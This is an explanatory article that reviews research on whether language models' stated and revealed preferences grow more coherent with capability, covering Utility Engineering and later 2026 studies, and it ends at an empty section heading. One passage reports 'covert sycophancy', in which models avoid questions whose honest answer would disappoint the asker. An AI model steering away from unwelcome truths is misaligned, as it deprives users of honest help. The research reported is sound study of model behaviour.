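# Do language models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow?

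## What does it mean to say that a language model has coherent preferences?

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text, usually first to predict the next word and then to answer people as an assistant. If asked whether it would prefer to receive a kayak or to see global poverty fall by ten per cent, such a model will usually pick one. A single answer means little, but researchers can ask about thousands of pairs of outcomes and check whether one ranking of all the outcomes could account for the answers. A model's preference coherence is the degree to which its answers fit such a ranking. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of whether coherence increases as models grow.

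The vocabulary comes from decision theory, which studies how an agent's choices, desires and beliefs relate to one another. It suits people better than programs. When researchers write that a model prefers x to y, they have observed that it picks x over y more often than not in its answers.

### Rankings and utility functions

A preference is a comparison that ranks one thing above another for some agent. It does not imply that either is good; a person may prefer a broken arm to a broken leg. An agent can also be indifferent, ranking two things equally, which is different from having no view about how they compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Preferences are *complete* when they have no such gaps, so that for any x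 and y, the agent prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent.

Preferences are *transitive* when an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The simplest violation is a preference cycle, in which the agent prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Decision theorists often call complete and transitive preferences rational. Mazeika and colleagues instead chose the word "coherent", which has fewer connotations.

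The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each trade up. She starts with A. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the process. The argument assumes that she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, and philosophers dispute how much it proves. Cycles can also arise without carelessness. Someone choosing among three cars might compare one pair by speed, another by safety and the last by looks, and form a cycle that she would repeat if asked again the next day.

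A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive (*Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). If the preferences have no gaps or cycles, the outcomes can be ranked from worst to best, with ties sharing a rank, and the rank numbers form a utility function. If there is a cycle, x would need a higher number than y, y a higher number than z, and z a higher number than x, which is impossible. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 1,000. The numbers also don't measure pleasure, as utility did for earlier economists.

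To express *how much* better one outcome is than another, decision theorists turn to lotteries, options that yield one outcome or another with known chances. An agent has the expected utility property if it values every lottery at the probability-weighted average of what the lottery might yield:

U(L) = E[U(o)]

Here L is the lottery, o is an outcome drawn from it, and E stands for the average. Suppose that, for a traveller, a holiday in Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and one in Cardiff has a utility of 1. The traveller is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The ticket has an average utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4.

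Maximizing expected utility requires more than transitive preferences. An agent can rank every outcome without a cycle and still value a lottery at something other than the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, as many people do when one of the options is a guaranteed prize. To test a language model, researchers ask about a lottery in the same way as any other outcome, estimate its utility from the answers, and compare that with the average calculated from the separately estimated utilities of the prizes.

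### Putting the question to a model

The standard way to measure a language model's preferences is the forced choice, a question that requires the model to pick one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues described two states of the world, labeled A and B, asked the model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". Their list of 500 outcomes included both minor and major events, such as receiving ten dollars, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a rise in interest rates, AIs gaining citizenship in Japan, and a devastating asteroid impact.

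A model forced to choose between two outcomes gives an answer whether or not it has a preference, because it has no way to report that it lacks one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same issue for people: if we define preference as choice and assume that a choice must be made, completeness follows automatically. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, measuring how strongly a model's answers favoured one outcome over the other when the same comparison was presented in different forms.

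A language model may give different answers to the same question, so asking about each pair once is not enough. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, or to a sharpened or flattened version of them. In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues used the unmodified probabilities and asked each question ten times.

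The researchers also asked the question in both orders, because models can show position bias, a tendency to pick an option for its place or label rather than for what it describes. Suppose a model sees the kayak as option A ten times and picks it nine times, then sees it as option B ten times and picks it five times. The kayak has won 14 of 20 comparisons, so the researchers record a probability of 0.7 that the model prefers it. If a model always answers "A", the kayak wins 10 of 20 comparisons and the recorded probability is 0.5, the same as for an indifferent model. Averaging the two orders therefore treats this position bias as indifference, though whether it is indifference is a matter of interpretation.

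Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Asking about every pair ten times in each order would require almost 2.5 million answers per model, so the researchers sampled pairs. They began with a random set in which each outcome appeared equally often and made a first estimate of the utilities. Then they repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few earlier pairs, and updated the estimates each time.

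### From counts to utilities

Real answers are never perfectly tidy, so no ordinary utility function will match all of them. The usual remedy is a statistical model in which utility itself wobbles. According to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), this approach to paired comparisons goes back to Thurstone's work of 1927. In the Thurstonian model each outcome has a bell-shaped spread of utility, with a mean μ and a variance σ² (a measure of the width of the spread). For each comparison, imagine drawing one value from x's spread and one from y's; the higher draw wins. The probability that x wins is then

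P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve lying below it. Take means one apart and both variances equal to 1. The fraction is 1/√2, about 0.71, and Φ gives about 0.76, so x should win roughly three comparisons in four. Move the means two apart and x wins 92 per cent of the time. Leave them one apart but raise both variances to 4, and its share drops to 64 per cent. Equal means always give one half.

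A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded probabilities. It will find some for any set of answers, however chaotic, and they will always give a consistent ranking, because in the fitted model x is more likely than y to be chosen exactly when its mean is higher. The evidence for coherence is therefore how well the utility function fits the answers, not the fact that one can be fitted.

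Some researchers use the Bradley-Terry model instead. It gives each outcome a single score s and makes the probability that x beats y equal to e^sx/(e^sx + e^sy). Its random part follows a logistic curve, which differs slightly from the Thurstonian model's normal curve. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the two models' estimates as nearly identical when the Thurstonian model is in its common simplified form. *Utility Engineering* uses a more flexible Thurstonian model that fits a separate variance for every outcome.

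A utility model with two adjustable numbers per outcome has a thousand of them for 500 outcomes, so it can fit accidents in the answers it has seen. To guard against this, researchers fit the utilities to some of the comparisons and use them to predict the rest. Held-out accuracy is the share of these predictions that are right, meaning that the outcome with the higher fitted utility is also the one the language model chose more often. Guessing scores about 50 per cent. Near-ties lower the accuracy even when the ranking is good, because luck decides which of two almost equal outcomes is chosen more often in a handful of draws.

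### How many cycles would coin flips produce?

The other common measure is the cycle rate, the fraction of randomly chosen triples of outcomes for which the three pairwise choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) explain in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* that any longer cycle in a full set of pairwise choices contains a cycle of three, so a set with no three-way cycles is transitive.

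Suppose coin flips decided which outcome in each pair was preferred. Three outcomes make three pairs, so there are eight equally likely results. Six are ordinary rankings, one for each way of putting three things in order. The other two are cycles, one in each direction. On average, then, a quarter of triples would form cycles, and three quarters would look orderly by chance. A cycle rate of 10 per cent is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because random choices would produce a rate of only 25 per cent.

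For a long list of outcomes, one quarter is also about the highest cycle rate possible. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya consider items split into three equal groups that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with coin flips deciding only the contests within a group. The expected cycle rate is again one quarter, so we cannot tell from the rate alone whether an agent has no preferences or has firm but circular ones.

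Noise can make a model's choices cyclic even when the model has one fixed ranking. Suppose each answer independently follows that ranking with probability p. The choices among three options form a cycle in two cases. Either the two choices between neighbours follow the ranking and the choice between top and bottom goes against it, with probability p × p × (1 − p), or all three choices are reversed, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. The total probability of a cycle is therefore p(1 − p).

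| Chance that an answer follows the ranking | Share of triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | about 1% |

The underlying ranking is as orderly at 80 per cent as at 99, and only the noise differs. So when the cycle rate falls from one model to the next, the second model may have a better-ordered ranking or may just answer more steadily, and we cannot tell which from the rate alone.

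The choice of outcomes also affects how many cycles appear. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) shows that when items are evenly spaced on a Bradley-Terry scale, almost all cycles come from items close together on the scale, because noise rarely reverses a choice between distant ones. A list full of contrasts like an asteroid impact versus a free kayak will therefore yield few cycles from nearly any model that understands the words.

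Pokharel and colleagues also distinguish consistency within one round of questions from stability between rounds. A judge who ranks the options at random each morning and answers by that ranking all day will give answers that contain no cycles within a day but change from day to day.

### Which preferences, and which models

The forced-choice question collects stated preferences, which are answers that have no consequences. A revealed preference is what a model chooses when it must then do or receive what it chose, as when it picks one of two tasks and has to carry it out. The idea comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Stated and revealed preferences can differ, so a coherent set of one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

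Claims that coherence grows "with scale" can also confuse scale with capability. Scale is how many adjustable numbers a model contains and how much text and computing power went into setting them. Capability is how well the model scores on tests of ability. Mazeika and colleagues compared their models chiefly by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, so most of their trends show how coherence changes with capability. Larger models tend to score higher, but a recent small model can beat an older one several times its size.

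The first stage of training, on a large body of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a persona, a character it plays by default in conversation. The models on the main list in *Utility Engineering* are chat models, which have been through both stages. If a chat model's answers are coherent, the coherence could therefore come from the original text, the later training, or the persona.

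The instruction to reply with a single letter also leaves no room for written reasoning, whereas many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A model that reasons first may choose differently, and its choices may be more or less consistent, so results from one format may not hold for the other.

### What coherence does not imply

Decision theory does not address which desires are appropriate, so an agent that always prefers outcomes in which more people die can be perfectly coherent. Similarly, Pokharel and colleagues note that their own consistency measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

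A coherent ranking does not have to be simple or principled. If a model ranks five hundred outcomes in an arbitrary but fixed order, its preferences are as transitive as if it had ranked them by a moral theory. Coherence therefore differs from value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for the process by which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones.

A high coherence score cannot establish that a language model acts to bring about the outcomes it picks, or that it feels anything about them. A few lines of code that always pick whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet would also score highly. The program's choices never form a cycle or depend on the order in which the options are presented, and after enough comparisons a fitted utility function will predict its remaining choices almost without error. Yet the program takes no steps to bring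 about the outcomes it picks, and nobody supposes that it feels anything about them. A language model is far more complicated and may differ from the program on both counts.

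## What did the first large study of scale and coherence find?

Mazeika and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, released their study in February 2025 and published a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They found that the higher a chat model scored on MMLU, the better a single utility function described its answers. From this they concluded that value systems have "already emerged" in AIs. Their measurements are mostly consistent with one another but don't fully support that conclusion.

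### The models and the questions

In the main text, the researchers say they tested 18 open models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. Their appendix lists 33 chat models for "most experiments", 28 of them open, and their chart comparing the models' utilities includes 21, so the sample apparently varied between tests. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, has half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest with a published size, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion. The proprietary models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

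Mazeika and colleagues report 500 outcomes, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a later study that borrowed the design and used 50 of the outcomes, counts 510 in 30 subject areas. A computer needs roughly N log₂ N comparisons to sort a list of N items, and the researchers allowed twice that number. For 500 outcomes this came to 8,965 pairs, about 7 per cent of all possible pairs, and each outcome appeared in about 36 of them. Each model answered each pair ten times in each order, giving almost 180,000 answers per model.

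The adaptive procedure favours pairs of outcomes with similar utilities, which are the hardest to predict. For the held-out test, the researchers drew pairs at random instead. Many random pairs contain outcomes with very different utilities, so a high score is easier to reach on them than on pairs with similar utilities.

The unmodified probabilities correspond to a temperature of 1. The researchers also tried other temperatures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the fitted means hardly changed (correlations above 0.99). For GPT-4o, the number of samples mattered more than the temperature.

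### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

The researchers measured decisiveness as the share of a model's twenty answers to a pair that went to the outcome it chose more often, averaged over all pairs. GPT-4o scored 90.3 per cent. The conference version added a baseline, a simulated respondent that answers "A" or "B" at random, which scored 58.7 per cent. The baseline is above 50 because twenty random answers rarely split exactly ten and ten.

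Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0 per cent of its held-out choices, while utilities fitted to the baseline's random answers predicted 50.3 per cent. The high accuracy for GPT-4o therefore can't be explained by a flexible model fitting noise.

The figures for cycles are less consistent, so the downward trend deserves more trust than the exact levels. Mazeika and colleagues write that the probability of a cycle drops below 1 per cent for the largest models. But they also give the base-10 logarithm of GPT-4o's cycle probability as −1.61, or about 2.5 per cent, and GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models in their comparison chart. On the same scale, the random baseline is 33 per cent, although fair coin flips should produce cycles only 25 per cent of the time.

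These three results look like separate confirmations of one another, but steadier answers alone could produce all of them. Imagine a model with one fixed ranking of the outcomes, whose single answers follow that ranking 60 per cent of the time. After twenty answers per pair, with ties split evenly, the majority agrees with the ranking in about 81 per cent of pairs, and about 15 per cent of triples form cycles. Now let single answers follow the ranking 70 per cent of the time:

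| Single answers that follow the ranking | Pairs where the majority of twenty follows it | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81% | 15% |
| 70% | 97% | 3% |

In this example, a modest gain in consistency turns a poor fit into an excellent one, even though the underlying ranking stays the same. An actual model's results would be less neat because real pairs differ in difficulty. Still, the example shows how weaker models could have much the same ranking as stronger ones and only report it less reliably, which the researchers do not rule out. The weaker models may also have no ranking at all.

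A good fit also doesn't guarantee that a model's preferences are well ordered in detail. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that a base model called GLM-4.5 scored only 10 per cent on a strict test of order, even though its choices were predictable well above chance.

### Lotteries, means and delays

The researchers next tested the expected utility property, which requires a lottery's utility to equal the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Some lotteries stated the odds, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. The gap between a lottery's estimated utility and this average shrank as MMLU scores rose. In the researchers' plot, the gap ranges from about 1 in the worst cases to about 0.3 in the best, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. The best models therefore came close to satisfying the property, but not exactly.

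In other lotteries the odds were only implied. For example, the outcome "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be worth the average value of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap shrank here too, though its link with MMLU was weaker. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use their knowledge of the world to value outcomes and do more than plug stated odds into a formula. That seems reasonable, but noisy answers make utility estimates worse for both prizes and lotteries, so a drop in noise alone would produce some of the improvement.

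The researchers then asked whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states, linked by probabilities. (A system that moves between states with fixed probabilities is called a Markov process.) In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not, and ends up either promoted or burnt out. Hard work gives a 70 per cent chance of promotion, and no hard work gives 20 per cent. If Bob's starting states matter only for where they lead, then

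V(start) = P(promoted) × r(promoted) + P(burnt out) × r(burnt out)

where r is the reward attached to each ending. Set the reward for promotion at 1 and for burning out at 0. Working hard should then be worth 0.7 and not working 0.2. For each scenario the researchers looked for the rewards that best reproduced the model's own utilities for the four states, and recorded the error that remained. The error was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores.

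As a control, they substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made promotion less likely. The error stayed high and the trend disappeared. This shows that the good fit depends on realistic links between causes and effects, but not quite that the models base their ratings of hard work on its consequences. Many texts praise hard work regardless of its results. A model that had simply absorbed that praise would rate the starting states in the same order, so the realistic probabilities would fit its ratings better too. A stronger test would be to tell the model that hard work backfires at this particular company and see whether its rating of hard work falls.

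An experiment on delayed rewards complicates the finding that coherence grows with scale. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. They worked out how much future money each model treated as equal to $1,000 today, and compared two formulas for how value shrinks with delay. Under exponential discounting, each month of waiting removes the same fraction of the value. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value after n months is multiplied by 1/(1 + kn), where k measures impatience, so each early month removes a larger fraction than each later one. More capable models' choices came closer to the hyperbolic curve, as people's do. The researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

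Hyperbolic discounters change their minds as time passes. With k at 0.1, $1,200 in three months is worth 1,200/1.3, or about $923, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth about $455 and the $1,200 is worth $480, so the agent prefers to wait. A year later, if it still discounts in the same way, it will want to reverse that choice. An agent that discounted exponentially would have no reason to. At any one moment, the hyperbolic agent's preferences contain no cycle, so they would count as coherent on every measure in the previous section. On this point, the more capable models moved closer to the human pattern of inconsistency over time.

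### Free answers and internal activations

The evidence so far comes from single-letter answers. To test whether the utilities carried over to ordinary text, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire if they could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

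How far 60 per cent exceeds chance depends on the number of options. A random pick would match 20 per cent of the time with five paintings and 5 per cent with twenty. The result would be far above chance in either case, though the largest models could still name something other than their supposed favourite more than a third of the time. The researchers call the measure "utility maximization", which is a strong name for it. The model only answers a second question about what it would prefer, without acting on the answer, so the result shows that two ways of asking give related answers.

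The researchers also studied the activations of some of the open models, which are the long lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads text. They used linear probes, formulas that multiply each of these numbers by a weight and add up the results. They showed a model each outcome on its own and trained probes to predict the outcome's mean utility and variance from the activations. They then tested how well the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices.

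The best probe did little better than chance for Llama 3.2 1B. It did better for Llama 3.1 8B, and for Llama 3.3 70B it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices. In a comparison of four Qwen and Llama models, the probes worked better in deeper layers and in the two larger models.

After reading only one outcome, a large model has already computed something that helps predict whether it will prefer that outcome to others it has not yet seen. This is the study's best evidence that the ranking is more than a summary researchers fitted to the model's choices. If each comparison were an unrelated reaction to a pair of sentences, the model would not compute this information from one outcome alone.

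The probe could be reading the model's sense of whether people would call an event good or bad, rather than the model's own preferences. A model needs that sense just to continue a news story about the event. A successful probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it to choose. To test whether it does, researchers would have to alter the activations along the direction that the probe identifies and check that the choices change accordingly. The comparison across sizes also needs a control, because larger models have longer lists of activations, which give a probe more inputs, and richer representations of most things. If probes for, say, an outcome's likely cost improved just as quickly with size, the improvement would have little to do with values in particular.

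### Why do different models agree?

Models with higher MMLU scores also had more similar rankings, a pattern Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. They listed each model's 500 utilities and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of lists, a number from −1 to 1 that is high when two models place the same outcomes high and the same outcomes low. Across the 21 models compared, similarity was higher among the higher-scoring models, even when they came from different model families.

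The researchers also grouped each model with its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score, measured the spread of the five models' utilities for each outcome, and averaged over outcomes. This gave a more dramatic figure, a correlation of −0.98 between spread and MMLU score. But neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the points and makes almost any trend look cleaner. Three of the five highest-scoring models in the grid are also versions of Meta's Llama 3, so one would expect their utilities to be similar.

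Noise matters here as well. Measurement error makes two lists look less alike than they are, roughly according to

observed similarity = true similarity × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in each list that are not noise. Suppose two models have a true similarity of 0.9. If half the variation in each list is noise, the observed similarity is 0.45. If only a twentieth is noise, it is about 0.86. Two pairs of models with the same underlying agreement could thus sit at opposite ends of the grid.

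Even so, the agreement among capable models is a real finding, because coherence does not require it. Two models could each have a perfectly consistent ranking and disagree about everything. The researchers suspect that the models agree because they learned from overlapping text. Similar post-training could also produce agreement, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects because all the models on the main list are chat models. The researchers also note that the questions do not specify the current state of the world. A model that believes cancer has already been cured might assign little value to the news of a cure, so two models with the same values could still give different utilities. The researchers report that this caused little distortion in practice.

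### Is it size, ability or training?

Mazeika and colleagues usually say that coherence grows "with scale", but the horizontal axis of their plots is MMLU accuracy. The correlations they report, on a scale from −1 to 1, are these:

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 0.87 |
| Probability of a cycle (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Held-out accuracy of the utility function | 0.76 |
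| Error on lotteries with stated odds | −0.87 |
| Error on lotteries with implied odds | −0.68 |
| Error in the test of instrumental value | −0.56 |
| Distance from hyperbolic discounting | −0.58 |
| Free answers that match the highest utility | 0.87 |

Most of these correlations are strong for a comparison of a few dozen models. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so MMLU accounts for 57 per cent of the variation in held-out accuracy and 31 per cent of the variation in the test of instrumental value.

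A model's MMLU score often does not track its size. In the researchers' ordering, Llama 2 13B comes below Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has less than an eighth as many parameters. The Qwen model is newer, and its developers used different training data and a different procedure to turn it into an assistant. Any of these differences could affect both its MMLU score and the coherence of its answers. Developers have not published the sizes of the proprietary models, so outsiders could not plot those models by size.

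Part of the correlation between MMLU scores and coherence may also come from the format the two tests share. A model usually answers MMLU's multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the right option, and it answers the preference questions by giving the letter of the description it prefers. A small model that mixes up the labels will do badly on MMLU and will look incoherent in its preferences, whatever it knows about the things described. Comparing coherence with a test of ability that has no lettered options would give some idea of how much of the correlation comes from the format.

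To isolate the effect of size, one would train several models on the same data with the same post-training and vary only the number of parameters. The study's seven Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, approximate this. The researchers emphasise correlations that pool all the model families, but models from the same family are not independent pieces of evidence. A trend within the Qwen2.5 family would be better evidence about scale, though it still couldn't separate size from ability, because the models' MMLU scores rise with size.

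*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the link with capability again on new material. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models of different sizes within two families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, but it tested whether their decisions fit their stated beliefs, not how they ranked outcomes. Each model stated how likely something was, then made a decision whose best answer followed from that belief and the given payoffs. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated beliefs. The larger models did barely better than the smaller ones, but further training on such problems reduced the error in all six models, which had only 2 to 12 billion parameters.

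The 2025 correlations support the claim that, among models companies had released by then, those that did better on exams also gave more coherent answers about preferences. The correlations are much weaker evidence that adding parameters makes preferences coherent.

### From orderly answers to a value system

In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues say they have established that language models have "meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense". Taken literally, this claim adds little to the measurements. The capable models' answers were fairly close to complete and transitive, but a program that always picks the alphabetically first outcome would meet the same standard.

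Elsewhere the researchers clearly mean more. An opening diagram contrasts the old view, in which AIs passively follow instructions, with the researchers' view, in which AIs are "acquiring their own goals and values" and utility maximization shapes their outputs. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety, also describes models as "optimizing for internally learned values". The researchers did soften the February version's phrase "genuine internal utilities" by removing the word "genuine" for the conference version.

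The study makes a serious case that chatbots' preferences are not random. The fitted utilities changed little when the researchers reworded the questions, and probes found traces of them in the models' activations. The models' open-ended answers also tended to agree with the utilities. The ranking included valuations that no developer is likely to have asked for, such as unequal worth for lives in different countries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only repeats what its makers told it to say.

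But a value system in the ordinary sense leads an agent to act in some ways and avoid others, even when nobody is asking about its values. None of these experiments gave a model anything to gain or lose, or any means of bringing about the outcome it chose. A model that was good at predicting what a thoughtful assistant would say to such questions would pass nearly all of them. It would be decisive, avoid cycles, understand lotteries and name a sensible painting, and its activations would carry the information it needed. The data don't show whether there is any further fact about what the model itself wants. In an appendix, the researchers say more cautiously that, for language models that are not agents, their method tests whether some coherent utility function could rationalize the outputs.

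They also acknowledge that a utility function can only awkwardly express moral rules that forbid an act however good its results, because it has to assign infinite values. They conclude that utilities are necessary but "not sufficient" for a complete account of value.

One of their side experiments raises the question of whose values the method measures. The researchers told a model that it was a particular American politician, asked it the usual questions, and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Changing an opening line of instruction was enough to produce a very different ranking without changing the model's parameters. The main results describe the ranking each model gives without an assigned identity.

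## Has the trend held on newer models and on choices with consequences?

Mazeika and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the models' answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made twenty models, most of them newer, carry out the tasks they chose. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues measured in several ways which experiences models treat as good or bad for themselves, and checked whether the measures agreed. Both groups report more consistency in more capable models.

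### Choosing a task and then doing it

The models in the first study came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of them score close to the maximum on MMLU, so Wang and colleagues compared them by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In every trial, a model was given two tasks in random order, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply, and then did the task it had picked.

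Economists use similar designs because people who will get what they choose have a reason to choose what they want. For a language model, the only consequence is having to do the task it chooses, and nobody knows whether that gives it such a reason. The researchers did not also ask the models about the same pairs hypothetically, so we can't tell whether having to do the task changed any choices.

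In the first experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same job, the long one with twice as many items. Three jobs were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically, writing numbers as Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). At the same length of output, models usually picked the short version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones. This gap, which the researchers call tedium aversion, was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second result could be chance (p = 0.10). Unlike the creative jobs, the tedious ones have right and wrong answers, so a model that favoured work it could finish without a mistake might show the same gap.

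In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and added 20 "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, they first let the models write about anything they liked. The models mostly wrote contemplative essays on subjects like memory and attention. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote Quora-style questions that such essays might answer, including one about what makes fungi so special.

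Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first, ahead of requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. All twenty models avoided requests for recommendations or ethical judgments. A model would typically pick its top category over its bottom one 97 per cent of the time. Llama wrote the leisure questions and people wrote all the others, so part of the preference for leisure could be a preference for machine-written wording. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling Llama to copy the messy style of real questions.

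Models also avoided questions when the asker would not want to hear the honest answer. The researchers estimate that models would choose such a question only about one time in seven over an otherwise similar question without this feature. They call this covert sycophancy, because the model answers something else and so avoids disappointing the asker. However, the models always had another question to choose, so this doesn't show that they would avoid the unwelcome one if it were the only one.

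The third experiment used GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work tasks. Models began the task they had chosen, but to save money the researchers cut them off without warning after 300 tokens (words or parts of words). The models most preferred professional, scientific and technical work, and least preferred real estate, retail and finance. They agreed less about work than about questions. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.53 for sectors of work and 0.79 for categories of question.

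### Do more capable models still produce fewer cycles?

Wang and colleagues compared each question with nine others, one from each of the other categories, which gives 2,400 triples per model. Fewer triples tended to form cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the share that did. More capable models also tended to have stronger preferences, measured as the average distance of a model's fitted choice probabilities from 50 per cent. The correlation between capability and preference strength was 0.51 on these questions and 0.55 on the work tasks.

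The results for cycles and strength partly reflect the same thing. Every triple compares three different types of question, and noise seldom reverses a choice between items that the model values very differently. A model with stronger preferences among these types will therefore produce fewer cycles, even if its underlying ranking is no more orderly than another model's.

The researchers repeated the analysis with six other measures in place of the Intelligence Index. Cycles among questions fell as each measure increased, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.82, so the trend does not depend on one choice of test. But one of the six measures was the model's release date, and its correlation was about as strong as the rest (−0.69). These data therefore can't separate ability from anything else that changed as developers released newer models.

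One such change is the ability to write out reasoning before answering. The study's six lowest-scoring models answered without reasoning, while the six highest-scoring models could all reason first. The researchers separated reasoning models from the others when they analysed tedium, but they pooled all twenty when they calculated the correlations for coherence. Some of the trend may therefore come from reasoning, which developers can often switch on or off in the same model.

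### Is position bias a form of incoherence?

The models that could reason also had much weaker position biases. When choosing between two equally attractive work tasks, a model with the average bias of those that never reasoned would pick the task in its favoured position 92 per cent of the time. For the models that could reason, the figure was 64 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias, with odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option.

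The researchers removed position bias when they calculated preference strength, but they counted cycles in the raw choices. They then checked what happened without the most biased models, meaning those that would pick one position at least 76 per cent of the time between equally attractive options:

| Correlation between capability and cycles | All 20 models | Without strongly biased models |
|---|---|---|
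| Questions | −0.67 | −0.60 (14 models) |
| Questions, by rank | −0.65 | −0.43 (14 models) |
| Work tasks | −0.41 to −0.63 | −0.25 (13 models) |
| Work tasks, by rank | −0.44 to −0.70 | −0.22 (13 models) |

The ranges for work tasks cover the six alternative yardsticks; the other figures use the Intelligence Index. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. For questions, the rank correlation among the remaining models is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). For work tasks, most of the trend disappears.

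Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the results for all twenty models more representative. They argue that cyclic choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from an inconsistent ranking. This is right for some purposes. For example, a money pump requires only cyclic choices, and a dealer who controlled the order of the options could lead a strongly biased model around a cycle whenever they liked.

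The argument fails for the question of whether preferences become better ordered, because the cycles depend on the order in which the researchers presented the options. If a model always picks the first option and each pair appears once in random order, its choices amount to coin flips and about a quarter of triples form cycles. If each pair appears in alphabetical order, the same model never produces a cycle and gets a perfect score. Neither score reflects its preferences among tasks.

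The filtered results are inconclusive too. With only 13 models, the observed correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and +0.35. The filter also removed mostly weak models, which are most needed to reveal a trend. A better test would present every pair in both orders and count cycles only among choices that stay the same when the order is swapped.

The preference strength figures are the study's best evidence that something besides position bias changes with capability, since the researchers had already adjusted for that bias. But they calculated strength from the fitted scores, so the figures can't reveal cycles in the preferences.

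### Do different measures of preference agree?

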